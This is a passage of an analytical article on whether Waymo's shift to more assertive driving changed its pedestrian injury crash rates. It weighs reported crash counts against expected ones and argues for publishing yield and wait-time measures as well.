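The driving style of Waymo's cars changed during the period these totals cover. The IIHS comparison stops at the end of 2024, before Waymo described its cars as confidently assertive. Waymo's own totals mix miles from before and after the change, but its successive reports allow a rough comparison of the two periods.

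Waymo reported 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than expected over its first 56.7 million driverless miles, which it completed around the start of 2025. Its analysis to December 2025 covered 170.7 million miles and showed the same 92% reduction, with five crashes compared with 66 expected. By June 2026, the total had grown by about 100 million miles, partly because Waymo added Atlanta. Pedestrian injury crashes had increased by two, compared with an expected increase of 27.

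These figures show no sign that assertive driving led to more injuries, and they make a large increase unlikely. If the rate had doubled after December 2025, the expected number of crashes over the extra miles would have been about six, and the chance of seeing two or fewer would have been about 7%. An increase of a third could easily have gone unnoticed. Some of the change in driving style also came before December 2025, so the comparison does not cleanly separate the old driving from the new.

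Fleets with low injury rates can treat pedestrians very differently. Injury totals don't include the car that drives past a man waiting at a crosswalk, the car that makes him jump back, or the family that stepped out in front of a stopped car and retreated when it moved. A fleet that frightened people into waiting until the road was empty might have an excellent crash record.

The record also does not show which part of the driving reduced crashes. Waymo's software reacts quickly, watches in every direction and never drives drunk. Those advantages could account for most of the reduction whether or not the cars brake like human drivers. The low crash rate does not show that Waymo was right to make its cars drive more like humans in 2025, because the rate was already about as low before that change.

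Other measurements would be more useful for deciding what automated vehicles should copy from human drivers, such as how often a car stops for someone at the kerb, how long that person waits, and how often someone who has started to cross slows down or turns back. The overhead cameras in Washington captured some of this for a handful of vehicles. Waymo's cars have cameras and go through thousands of such encounters, so the company could publish the same figures by city and month, which would also show whether they changed when the cars' driving did.
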